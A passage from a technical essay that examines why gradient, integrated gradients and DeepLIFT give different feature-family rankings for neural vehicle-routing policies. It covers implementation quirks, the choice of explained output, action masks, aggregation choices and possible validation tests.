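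Even with the new code, DeepLIFT's attributions depend on how the network is implemented. If a programmer writes attention as a matrix product, a softmax and another matrix product, each step gets its own rule. Fused attention does the same calculation in a single faster operation, for which DeepLIFT falls back to the ordinary derivative. Similarly, layer normalisation gets special rules when it is written out with squares, inverse square roots and products, but PyTorch's built-in version gets none. Replacing the written-out steps with the built-in operation to save time would leave the policy's decisions unchanged, apart from rounding, but could change its family ranking.

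DeepLIFT's results can also depend on the library and its version. According to a bug report on GitHub, the format of the gradients inside Captum's DeepLIFT changed between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0. Some code was still written for the old format and used only the first part of the gradient. The DeepLIFT in PyHealth, a library for medical prediction models, applies the Rescale rule only to activations that act on one number at a time and uses ordinary gradients for everything else.

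Captum can report any failure of completeness as a convergence delta, the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in the output. Using more steps can reduce the delta for integrated gradients, but DeepLIFT has no such steps, so a large delta there points to an operation without a suitable rule.

### A comparison on text

The attention layers of language models offer some evidence of how much this matters in practice. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared all the attribution methods in Captum on a network built on the language model RoBERTa. The network scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on setting and achieving goals. They used samples from four collections: tweets about COVID-19, film reviews, accounts of verbal aggression and very short tweets.

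The evaluation used two measures based on removing words. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes after removing the words with the highest absolute scores, and a larger change is better. Sufficiency measures how much it changes after keeping only those words, and a smaller change is better.

DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP did worst on both measures in all four collections, and integrated gradients did clearly better. On the short tweets, integrated gradients with 300 steps took 0.45 seconds per text, while DeepLIFT took 0.046 seconds.

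This fits the idea that DeepLIFT handles attention badly, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. GradientSHAP did just as poorly, although it averages ordinary gradients over random points and uses none of DeepLIFT's rules. Aghababaei and colleagues also tuned the baseline and the number of steps for integrated gradients on the same collections, but ran DeepLIFT in its reference implementation. Their tuned baseline kept the special symbols that mark the start and end of a text. DeepLIFT in Captum uses a baseline of zero for every input unless the user provides another, so the two methods may have used different baselines.

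The result is also in some tension with those of Ancona and colleagues, who found DeepLIFT a good substitute for integrated gradients on most of their networks. Most of those networks had no products of activations. The 2025 comparison is more relevant to a network with attention layers, despite its confounds.

### Errors from too few integration steps

Integrated gradients can also be inaccurate on a nonlinear function if it samples the line at too few points. For $1 - e^{-5x}$ with evenly spaced points ending at the actual input, the score is 0.766 with 10 points, 0.944 with 50 and 0.985 with 300, while the exact value is 0.993. The sum is too low because it applies the gradient at each point to the steeper stretch just before it.

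Captum's default Gauss–Legendre points suit this function much better, and five of them give 0.993. They lose much of this advantage on functions with kinks, and a ReLU network has a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

Aghababaei and colleagues measured the error as

$$\left|\frac{\sum_i a_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)}{F(x) - F(x')}\right|,$$

where $a_i$ is the score of input $i$. It fell as they raised the number of steps from 50 towards 300 and then levelled off for most baselines. Yet the comprehensiveness and sufficiency curves were almost identical for every number of steps from 50 to 1,000. Fewer steps made the sums less accurate without noticeably changing how well the top-ranked words accounted for the output.

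They also compared baselines and found that filling the text with RoBERTa's mask token gave the smallest integration error but the worst results on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A small error shows that the software computed the integral well, but not that the baseline suits the purpose.

Too few integration steps are therefore unlikely to explain all of the disagreement in the routing study, provided that Afifi used at least Captum's default of 50. A policy with layer normalisation might need more, because its output can change most steeply near the baseline.

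### A hypothesis about the large "other" share

DeepLIFT's treatment of products and normalisation might explain why it gave the largest share to "other" in the routing study. That family contains the running state, which skips the encoder, so the treatment could affect it differently from the customers' data. No published result tests this explanation.

Double counting in a single product is not enough to explain the pattern. The decoder compares the current situation with each customer by multiplying a vector that carries the running state by one that carries the customer's data. Suppose both vectors start from zero and everything before the product is linear. Ordinary derivatives then credit each vector with the whole product and integrated gradients credits each with half, so both methods give the two vectors equal shares.

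If the running state appears in both factors of a product while other inputs enter through sums, as in the artificial formula, DeepLIFT counts the running state's contribution twice and the other inputs' contributions once.

Alternatively, the customers' inputs could lose credit in the encoder. If the encoder contains layer normalisation or saturated attention, and DeepLIFT uses ordinary derivatives for them, some of the credit disappears before it reaches the orders and time windows. The running state bypasses those layers, so it would avoid this loss. This explanation fits the structure of the policies better, but products inside the encoder would have the opposite effect and inflate the customers' scores. Afifi does not describe the normalisation layers or say which version of Captum the study used, so we cannot tell which effect would be stronger.

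The convergence delta could help distinguish these explanations. Double counting tends to make the scores add up to too much, as in the artificial formula, where they total 4.3 instead of 3.3, while credit lost in the encoder tends to make them add up to too little. If both occurred, they could partly cancel, so a delta near zero would not rule out either.

A more direct test, which needs no retraining, would keep the trained policies and the baseline fixed and run DeepLIFT twice, once with ordinary derivatives for products and normalisation and once with a special rule for each. If the share of "other" fell to the level found by integrated gradients, the software's rules would account for most of the difference. If it stayed high, there would have to be another cause, perhaps a mismatch between the baselines or neurons that switch on and off along the line from baseline to input.

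## Which output is explained and how scores are added into families

An attribution method explains one number at a time, but a routing policy produces several for each decision, so the analyst has to choose one before running the method. The analyst then has to combine hundreds of scores into shares for a few families of inputs. These choices can change which family ranks first even if the policy, the method and the baseline stay the same.

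### Logit, log-probability and margin

The chosen customer's logit is the simplest output to explain, but it leaves out the competing customers. The log-probability includes them. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_a = u_a - \log \sum_b e^{u_b}.$$

By the chain rule, the derivative of the last term adds up $\partial u_b / \partial x_i$ over all actions, each with the weight $e^{u_b}/\sum_c e^{u_c}$. That weight is the probability $p_b$, so

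$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial u_a}{\partial x_i} - \sum_b p_b\,\frac{\partial u_b}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the chosen action's logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all actions' logit gradients. An input therefore makes an action more likely only if it raises that action's logit by more than the average. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, derives the same condition.

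Suppose A's logit is $3d + w$ and B's is $3d$, where $d$ is a demand input and $w$ a time-window input. At $w = 1$, A has a probability of 0.73 and B 0.27. The gradient scores are:

| Output | Demand, $d$ | Time window, $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| A's logit | 3 | 1 |
| A's log-probability | 0 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0 | 1 |

Demand gets three times the time window's score when the logit is explained, but the time window gets the entire score for each of the other two outputs. Demand raises the logits of A and B by the same amount, so it does not favor A over B. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give the same scores as the gradient for the logit and the margin.

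Another weakness of explaining the logit is that softmax ignores any term added equally to every logit, so training on the probabilities does not determine that term. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities near a given input but very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier by adding a term that depends on one corner of the image to every logit. This strongly distorted the logit-based explanations but left the probabilities and the explanations based on them unchanged. The paper notes that much of the argument extends to DeepLIFT. In a routing decoder that clips its logits to between −10 and 10, the shared term can still vary, but less freely.

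Lerma and Lucas generally favour outputs after the softmax, especially for integrated gradients. They make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish when the softmax saturates, which may do better with logits. The margin avoids both problems, since shared terms cancel in the subtraction and no softmax follows it. Its drawback is that it considers only one rival. The log-probability considers all of them, as a rearrangement of its gradient shows:

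$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{b \neq a} p_b \left(\frac{\partial u_a}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial u_b}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

Each bracket is the gradient of the margin against one rival, weighted by that rival's probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar formula for image heatmaps and says the choice of output is still debated.

The family shares in the routing study come from the analysis of why the policy chose an action. Afifi uses the margin separately, to explain why the policy preferred that action to its closest feasible rival. The shares therefore probably explain the chosen customer's logit, though Afifi does not say so outright. If so, inputs that raise every customer's logit could account for some of the roughly 60% of gradient attribution that went to capacity and demand on the attention policies.

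### Testing the outputs on images

In image classifiers, the choice of output makes a measurable difference. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a 2022 study by Wang and Wang on nine trained networks. They changed each image's pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient's signs. Following the gradient of the correct class's logit raised that logit. Following the gradient of its margin over the highest-scoring other class raised the correct class's probability and the network's accuracy instead, as did following the gradient of a contrast with all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities.

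That is roughly as expected, since a gradient points in the direction that raises its own output fastest. In a more informative second experiment, Eriksson and colleagues took photographs of birds for which the network gave a second species a probability above 0.1. They scored regions of each photograph with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, and blurred everything except the regions that counted in favour of the second species. The second species' average probability relative to the top species rose from 0.29 to 0.46 when they computed the scores from its logit, and to 0.76 when they computed them from its probability.

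*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that, for a picture with a zebra and an elephant, layer-wise relevance propagation produced almost the same maps for the two classes, each highlighting both animals. Contrasting each class with the others produced maps that distinguished the two animals.

### Chess pieces that affect every move

Researchers studying game-playing agents faced the same problem. Many such agents output a Q-value for each action, which estimates the future reward after taking it. Two early methods covered or blurred part of the screen and measured how much the outputs changed. One added up the changes over all actions, and the other used only the change in the chosen action's Q-value.

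*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the flaw with a chess position in which White's best move is a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes White's position much worse. Every move's Q-value therefore falls, and both early methods mark White's queen as important. The queen corresponds to $d$ in the two-customer example.

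Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. It then measures the drop $\Delta p$ in the chosen move's probability when a piece is removed. If all Q-values fall equally, $\Delta p$ is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity. They also want relevance, meaning that a piece should score low if removing it mainly changes the other moves. To measure this, they compare the probabilities of the other moves among themselves before and after, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero for identical distributions. The score is

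$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D}.$$

The discount for irrelevance can be small. Suppose the chosen move has a Q-value of 2 and two others have 1 each. Removing one piece lowers the chosen move's Q-value to 1, which gives $\Delta p = 0.24$ and a score of 0.39. Removing a different piece raises the Q-value of one of the other moves to 2.49, which gives the same $\Delta p$ and a score of 0.37. With only two possible moves, $D$ is always zero, so there is no discount.

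Whether this discount is desirable depends on the question. A dispatcher who asks why the van chose A over B would want to know that B's short time window made B unattractive. The margin includes that effect, whereas SARFA is designed to give less weight to effects on the alternatives.

Puri and colleagues showed 15 chess puzzles to 40 experienced players. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, and 41% and 25% with maps from the two older methods. The text describes the maps with the 25% result as slightly better than no map, which contradicts the published table. The study tests whether the maps help people find good moves, not whether they describe the agent correctly.

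Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, later tested the agents directly by hiding the whole screen, uncovering it in order of each map's scores, and recording how quickly the output recovered. They measured both the Q-value and the advantage, which is the part of the Q-value specific to the action rather than the situation. When they covered the screen in black, SARFA did best on the advantage in three of four games, and simple occlusion, which explains the chosen action's Q-value, did best on the Q-value in two. When they covered it with random noise, SARFA did worse than a random map on the advantage in Pac-Man, so the ranking depended on the cover as well as the output.

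Huber and colleagues also randomized the learned weights of the output layer. The method that adds up changes over all actions still produced nearly the same maps, although these weights determine which action the agent takes. Rewriting the method to explain only the chosen action fixed this.

### Reading claims into saliency maps

An explanation can be wrong even when it explains a suitable output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps, images that highlight high-scoring inputs, to explain game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers, only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some of the 46 were impossible to refute, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

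Atrey and colleagues propose stating each claim in three parts: which objects have high scores, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour follows. A researcher can then test the claim by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, high scores around a gap in the wall had suggested that agents learn to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the gap sideways, the high scores did not reliably move with the gap.

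In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Resetting, randomising, fixing or counting down the score harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the score's saliency stayed nearly the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly highlighted the score, because the agent used it, but they did not show how the agent used it or how much changing it would harm play. The experiments covered three kinds of saliency map, one based on the plain gradient.

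Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but cannot confirm them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still refers readers to their analysis. In the published version of their benchmark, Huber and colleagues object that when such a hypothesis fails, the fault could lie in the map or in the person's reading of it.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) try to limit speculative interpretation in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the scores of all pixels that belong to an object, average the totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and track the averages through training. They then check the patterns against the agents' behaviour and repeat key analyses with other attribution methods. A comparable interpretation of a routing policy would be that time windows have a large share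 of the total score because the policy avoids late arrivals. A researcher could test this by moving the windows and seeing whether the routes change.

### What an action mask hides

An action mask compares quantities, such as C's order and the crates on board, and returns yes or no. A small change in the load almost never changes the result, so the mask's derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

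Suppose the policy gives C a logit of 2.5 and A a logit of 2.0. C ordered five crates and the van has four, so the mask removes C and the van drives to A. With one more crate, the van would drive to C. Yet all three methods give a score of zero to the effect of the van's crate count through the mask. The gradient is zero at the actual input, and integrated gradients averages derivatives that are also zero. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule could in principle handle the jump, but Captum does not apply it to yes-or-no comparisons.

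The decoder also receives the load as an input, so the load may still get a score through that path. That score measures how the load shifts the logits of A and B, but does not account for the removal of C.

Methods that remove inputs and rerun the agent can also miss the effect of a mask. Puri and colleagues compare only the moves that are legal both before and after they remove a piece, so they leave out any move that the removal makes legal. To measure a mask's effect, a researcher has to change the input, recompute the mask and see which action the policy then takes.

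This matters for comparing regimes too, because a recourse policy has to respond to capacity through its logits.

### Completeness when the mask changes along the line

With integrated gradients, the user must decide how to handle the mask at the points between the baseline and the actual input. If the software recomputes the mask at each point, customers can become feasible or infeasible along the way, which makes the output jump.

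Take a baseline with six crates on board instead of four, and leave everything else as it is. Suppose also that the load affects the decision only through the mask. At the baseline, the policy can choose A, B or C, and A's log-probability is −1.10. At the actual input C is gone, and the log-probability is −0.31. The output has risen by 0.79, but its derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so the attributions add up to zero. In general,

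$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \text{IG}_i + \sum_k J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the size of the $k$-th jump along the line. More integration steps do not help, because the derivative contains no trace of the jumps.

If the output being explained is the masked logit and the chosen customer is infeasible at the baseline, the mask sets the baseline output to −10<sup>8</sup>. The scores would then have to add up to about 100 million.

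Using the actual decision's mask at every point removes the jumps. Completeness then holds again, but the baseline output is now computed with that mask too. In the example, the baseline log-probability also becomes −0.31 because C is missing there as well, so the load correctly gets zero credit for a change of zero. This is a sensible way to explain how the policy chose among the customers it could serve, but not why it could serve only those.

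How the software stores the load can affect whether a recomputed mask changes. Suppose the baseline sets every input to zero. If the load input is the number of crates left, then halfway along the line the van has two crates and C needs 2.5, so C stays infeasible. If the input is the number of crates already delivered, then halfway along the van has delivered three of ten crates and has seven left, so C is feasible until about 91% of the way.

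### Credit for earlier decisions

The van has four crates left because it has already delivered six. An explanation of the current decision treats those four crates as a given input, so any credit for them goes to the running state, not to the earlier orders that used up the other six.

Suppose the margin is $0.3\,l + 0.5\,w$, where $l$ is the number of crates left and $w$ is a time-window input. The van started with a capacity of $q = 10$ and delivered orders of $d_1 = 4$ and $d_2 = 2$, so

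$$l = q - d_1 - d_2.$$

For the current step alone, the gradient gives 0.5 to the time window and 0.3 to the running state. Tracing the load back to its origins gives 0.3 to the capacity and −0.3 to each order. The absolute values in the demand and capacity family then sum to 0.9, and the family ranks first.

Even the traced version is incomplete, because it holds the van's earlier stops fixed, and a larger first order might have sent the van elsewhere. The derivative leaves out those earlier choices because they are discrete, just as it leaves out the mask. Only rerunning the whole route with a changed order would capture this effect.

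The same issue affects the "other" family in the routing study. The recourse decoder receives the time slack at each step, which presumably compares an arrival time with the end of a window. If the software calculates the slack before passing it to the decoder, a policy that relies on the slack is using time windows, but the attribution is counted under "other". The same applies to remaining capacity and demand. A policy can therefore depend heavily on both constraints even when "other" has a large share.

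### Absolute and signed sums

The user can add the scores in each family with or without their signs, and this choice can change how the families rank. If a family has two inputs with scores of +2 and −1.8, its absolute sum is 3.8 and its signed sum is 0.2. It therefore ranks above a family with a single score of 1.0 by absolute sum, but below it by signed sum.

Neither signed nor absolute family sums are right in general. With integrated gradients, signed sums preserve completeness and show each family's net effect on the output. Absolute sums show the total size of its inputs' effects, regardless of direction. If some inputs in a family push strongly towards option A and others push strongly against it, the family can have a large absolute sum and a small signed one, and a dispatcher may want to know both.

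Absolute sums can exaggerate the importance of inputs that a network subtracts from each other. In the RL4CO environment, time windows are about 0.2 units long. Suppose a window opens at 2.2 and closes at 2.4, and the policy adds ten times its length, or 2, to the logit. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns +24 to the closing time and −22 to the opening time, for an absolute sum of 46. A demand input with a score of 5 would rank far below the window, although it contributes more to the logit.

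The gradient scores of the two times are 10 and −10, so their absolute sum is 20 however late in the day the window falls. If the attention policies rely on window length, this subtraction could be one reason why integrated gradients ranked time windows first, but only if the baseline was far from the actual times, such as zero.

### Sums, means and the number of inputs

A family's total also depends on how many inputs it contains. If one family has a single input with a score of 1.0 and another has three with 0.4 each, adding the scores ranks the second family higher (1.2 versus 1.0), but averaging them ranks it lower (0.4 versus 1.0).

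Afifi adds up the feature scores within each family. Each customer in that study has two coordinates, two kinds of demand (deliveries and return shipments), and three time inputs. If all seven had the same score, time windows would get 43% of the customers' total, and geometry and demand 29% each. Family size could therefore explain some of the lead that integrated gradients gives to time windows. It is not the whole explanation, since the gradient ranked demand first on the same policies with the same families.

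Averaging also has a problem, because adding an unimportant input to a family lowers its mean. For example, splitting demand into deliveries and return shipments could halve its mean on instances that have no returns. Sums are better for questions about a family as a whole, while means are better for questions about a typical input within it.

The number of customers also matters, because Afifi's formula averages over nodes. Suppose B's closing time scores 0.5 and the closing times of the other 49 customers score zero, so the average is 0.01. The remaining load belongs to the van, so it has only one score. If that score is 0.1 and the software does not divide it by 50, the load's score is ten times the average for closing times. Afifi does not say how the formula treats inputs that belong to no node. Leaving their scores undivided could inflate the share of "other" under every method.

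Beylier and colleagues add up scores without dividing by the size of the object, so a large object can get a high total just because it covers many pixels. They acknowledge that saliency is sensitive to size and compare controlled conditions to limit the problem.

### Averaging over steps and instances

A family ranking normally summarises thousands of decisions. One way to combine them is to calculate each family's share of the score for each decision and then average the shares, which gives every decision equal weight. Another is to add up the raw scores across decisions and calculate the shares at the end, which gives more weight to decisions with large scores.

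| Decision | Demand score | Time-window score | Demand share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The average demand share is 40%, so time windows rank first. The raw totals are 8.2 for demand and 2.8 for time windows, so demand makes up 75% of the combined total.

The choice of output to explain also affects these weights. With two feasible actions, the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the margin multiplied by the rival action's probability. That probability is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.0001 at a margin of 9. A sum of raw log-probability scores would therefore give a decision with a margin of 1 about 2,000 times the weight of one with a margin of 9 and the same margin gradient.

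At some steps, the policy has only one feasible action. In the routing study, a feasible alternative existed at 74% to 76% of steps for the hard-mask policies and at 81% to 86% for the recourse policies. When only one action is feasible, its probability is 1 whatever the inputs are, so the log-probability has a gradient of zero, and no margin exists. The logit still has a gradient, so an average of logit scores over all steps would include steps where the mask determined the action. Afifi does not say whether the family shares leave out these steps.

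Near-ties make the resulting ranking fragile. Suppose two families have average shares of 34% and 33% over 128 instances, and the difference between them typically varies by 15 points from one instance to the next. The standard error of the average difference is

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{128}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points},$$

so another sample could easily reverse the order. (Counting each decision separately would make the error look smaller than it is, because decisions within one instance share the same customers.)

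Near-ties between actions cause a different problem. If A and B are almost tied for first place, a tiny change can make B the chosen action. The gradient of the margin then reverses sign, which leaves absolute family shares unchanged, but an explanation of the chosen action's logit can change completely because it now explains B's logit instead of A's. An explanation of the margin can change when two actions are almost tied for second place, because the best alternative can switch from one to the other. In Afifi's study, policies that differed only in their training seed agreed on the best alternative about half the time.

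### Choices that reorder only one method

Some of these choices have the same effect on all three methods, while others can change one ranking and leave the rest alone.

| Choice | Gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin instead of logit | Removes what both logits share | Same | Same |
| Log-probability instead of margin, two feasible actions | Shares stay the same | Shares can change | Depends on the rule for the softmax |
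| Recomputing the mask instead of freezing it | No effect | Can change the scores | Can change the scores |
| Means instead of sums within families | Divides each family by its size | Same | Same |

The second row is the least obvious. Suppose the margin between A and B is

$$\Delta = 4\min(x, 0.5) + 4.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 0.5),$$

with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0. Along the line, $x$ raises the margin from 0 to 2 in the first half, and $y$ raises it from 2 to 4.2 in the second. Integrated gradients gives them 2.0 and 2.2, so $y$ ranks first.

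The log-probability rises steeply while the margin is small and then flattens. It gains 0.57 in the first half of the path and 0.11 in the second, so integrated gradients now ranks $x$ first, with 83% of the attribution. The gradient assigns all attribution to $y$ for both outputs, because $x$ has no effect at the actual input. DeepLIFT also keeps $y$ first if the software applies the Rescale rule to the last step as a function of the margin.

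A choice that rescales the family totals in the same way for every method can still reverse the ranking under one method and not another. If the time-window total is divided by three and the demand total by two, a time-window lead of 1.2 to 1.0 becomes a deficit of 0.4 to 0.5, but a lead of 3.0 to 1.0 remains a lead, of 1.0 to 0.5.

Afifi used the same formula to add scores into families for all three methods. If the methods had given identical scores, the family shares would also have been identical, so the formula alone cannot have caused the disagreement. But it can turn modest differences in scores into differences in which family has the largest share.

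## Whether a test can say which ranking is right

A test can show which of two family rankings is right only if both rankings measure the same thing and the test result depends on the families. The deletion test in the routing study does not meet the second condition, because it perturbs customers rather than families.

### Checking that the methods really disagree

Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step protocol for investigating a disagreement between two methods:

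1. Verify that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail.
2. Compare their baselines and the way they treat absent inputs.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps turn up no difference.

In the routing study, the gradient and integrated gradients differ at step 2 because the gradient has no baseline. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT might pass, but readers can't tell from the published details. Anyone with the trained policies could check by rerunning both methods with the same stated baseline and enough integration steps.

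Even if the disagreement survived, the protocol wouldn't show which ranking to believe. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They are right about the scores as mathematical objects, but an experiment can check what a dispatcher infers from them. A dispatcher who reads that time windows dominate will expect the van's choices to depend on time windows more than on orders.

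### Deleting customers

Afifi's deletion test adds up the absolute scores of each customer's features, perturbs the customers with the highest totals and reruns the decision. The three methods came out almost equal. The following explanation is an inference from the formulas, not a finding of the study. If the scores form a table with a row for each customer and a column for each feature, the deletion test uses only the row totals, and the family ranking uses only the column totals. Two invented methods, P and Q, show what this allows:

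| Customer | P, demand | P, time windows | Q, demand | Q, time windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both methods give B a total of 1.0 and A a total of 0.4, so the deletion test perturbs B for both and produces the same score. Yet P assigns 79% of the attribution to demand, while Q assigns 79% to time windows. The equal scores are therefore not evidence that both family rankings are right, and a difference in scores would not have shown which ranking was wrong.

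Afifi does not report how often the three methods chose the same customer. They could also tie by choosing different customers whose removal has a similar effect. The study also gives no result for a customer picked at random. If perturbing a random customer changed 45% of decisions, the roughly 47% for the highlighted customers would mean very little.

Afifi's companion paper of May 2026 contains another test at the level of customers. It keeps the data of the highest-ranked customers, replaces the rest with a baseline value, and checks whether the policy still makes the same choice. The set passes if the choice is the same in at least 80% of 70 noisy copies of the instance. On routing with time windows, Afifi found a passing set for 40 of 64 decisions, with a mean size of five customers out of 50 and a median of two. The failures were concentrated among decisions where the two best actions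 were nearly tied. A dispatcher can use a small passing set to see which customers to look at, but again not which of their features.

### Replacing one family at a time

A test that addresses the dispute has to change families. One version, which nobody appears to have published for these policies, would go like this:

1. Pick a decision and record the action.
2. Draw another valid instance at random as a donor, and copy its values for one family into the original instance. Leave the other families alone.
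3. Rerun the decision from the same partial route.
4. Repeat with many donors, and then with the other families.

The result for a family is the fraction of replacements that change the action:

$$R_{\text{fam}} = \Pr_{x'}\big[\,a^*(x'_{\text{fam}},\, x_{\text{rest}}) \neq a^*(x)\,\big],$$

where $x'$ is the donor and $a^*$ is the action the policy picks. If replacing the time windows changes the action 60% of the time and replacing the orders changes it 25% of the time, the policy's choices depend more on time windows than on orders, at least over the range of values that occur in the data. Changing the units of an input has no effect on these rates. With 128 independent instances and one donor each, the standard error of a rate is at most 4.4 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of that size.

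Using many donors also avoids a known weakness of deletion tests, their reliance on a single replacement value. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores image explanations by subtracting a deletion curve from an insertion curve. These curves track the output as pixels disappear or appear in order of their attribution scores. The paper notes that such evaluations can be sensitive to hyperparameters, so it repeats them with different perturbations.

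The most serious problem with the replacement test is that a mixture of two valid instances may not be valid. In the RL4CO environment, a customer's window never opens before a van could arrive from the depot. If the windows come from one instance and the locations from another, a van may be unable to reach a customer in time, even straight from the depot. Replacing a whole family still ensures that orders are positive and that each window opens before it closes, which random noise does not. When Afifi added noise to all the inputs without any filter, only 19.3% of the changed instances passed basic checks, because the rest had negative orders or windows that closed before they opened.

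A policy may react to an impossible instance because it never saw one in training. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues in which this reaction to unfamiliar inputs could entirely account for an explanation's apparent faithfulness. The tester could discard every mixture with an unreachable customer, but the remaining donors would resemble the original in their windows and locations and not in their orders. The filter would therefore shrink the measured effects of windows and locations more than the effect of orders.

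Interactions are the other big problem. Suppose a policy avoids C if its order is large or its window is short, and both are true. Replacing only the orders or only the windows leaves C unattractive, so both families get a rate near zero, although together they determine whether the policy avoids C. The tester can also replace families in groups, and four families make only 15 groups. Ranking the families from these 15 rates requires a rule for sharing the credit, such as the Shapley value, and another rule could produce a different ranking.

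The test works poorly for the running state because the load left in the van depends on the orders already delivered. A donor's load would therefore contradict the route so far. If the tester replaces the orders and recomputes the load, the effect counts towards demand. This makes DeepLIFT's ranking, which favours the "other" family containing the running state, the hardest of the three to check this way.

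Even if the result were clean, the test would favor integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, because replacing a family makes a large change, and those methods come closer than the gradient to measuring the effect of large changes. A gradient ranking that failed the test could still be correct about very small changes.

A fairer test would use a policy whose most important input is already known. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol from Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks the shortcut words near the top. For routing, one could train a policy on instances in which the best next stop is always the one whose window closes first. If a method then failed to rank time windows first, that would be strong evidence against it. Ranking them first would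 be weaker evidence in its favor, because ordinary policies may combine their inputs in ways that the planted rule does not.

### Weighting scores by shadow prices

The May paper comes closest to a published test of family rankings for routing policies. It compares gradient × input with a version that weights each family by how tightly its constraints bind.

The weights come from a linear relaxation. Planning routes involves many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a van drives from A to B. The relaxation allows fractions, such as 0.4 of a trip, which makes the problem easy to solve but produces routes that nobody could drive. Its solution also gives each constraint a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable cost would change if the constraint were slightly looser. A constraint with room to spare has a shadow price of zero.

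Afifi takes the average absolute shadow price of the constraints in family $k$, written $\lambda_k$, and multiplies it by the family's total from gradient × input:

$$\Lambda_k = \lambda_k \sum_{i \in k} \left| x_i\,\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

Setting every $\lambda_k$ to 1 gives the unweighted version. Suppose the unweighted totals are 6 for time windows, 4 for geometry and 2 for capacity, and the shadow prices are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The weighted scores are then 0.6, 2.0 and 0.4, so geometry ranks first instead of time windows.

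Afifi defends the weights by arguing that families with larger input tensors (the arrays that each hold one kind of input) accumulate more gradient. For 50 customers, the time windows fill an array of 100 numbers and the orders fill one of 50, so summed scores favour time windows even on an instance where no window restricts the best routes.

Array size cannot fully explain the routing results, though. Coordinates also take two numbers per customer, so time windows have no real size advantage over geometry, the family that Afifi's reference answer favours. Averaging the unweighted scores within each family would have isolated the effect of size, but the paper does not report that comparison.

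The weights also have two drawbacks that Afifi does not discuss. Shadow prices depend on the instance and not on the policy, so two policies that decide differently get the same weights on the same instance. Shadow prices also depend on units. If a time constraint is written in minutes instead of hours, its shadow price falls by a factor of 60, while gradient × input stays the same. The weighting can therefore bring back the dependence on units that multiplying by the input had removed.

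### The results against a reference answer

For each decision, Afifi looks for the smallest feasible change that alters the policy's choice and takes the family of inputs changed as the reference answer. The search tries 128 random changes, each to a single family, such as all the orders. It discards changes that fail basic checks and keeps the smallest one that leads to a different action. A constraint solver then confirms that the changed instance is still valid.

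Afifi ran this on 384 decisions for each of three problems: routing with time windows, orienteering (one vehicle collects prizes within a travel budget) and flexible job-shop scheduling (a policy assigns operations to machines). The table shows how often each version ranked the reference family first.

| Problem | Decisions with a valid change | Unweighted | Weighted | Difference (95% interval) |
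|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 344 | 75.0% | 96.5% | 21.5 points (16.6 to 26.5) |
| Orienteering | 281 | 35.2% | 77.2% | 42.0 points (32.4 to 51.2) |
| Job-shop scheduling | 59 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

On routing, the weighted version alone was right in 81 cases, and the unweighted version alone was right in 7. Afifi predicted the tie on scheduling, because the family with the most gradient there also has the highest shadow price.

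These differences are large, but the intervals are probably too narrow because the 344 routing decisions come from at most 48 combinations of an instance and a trained policy, and decisions along one route are not independent.

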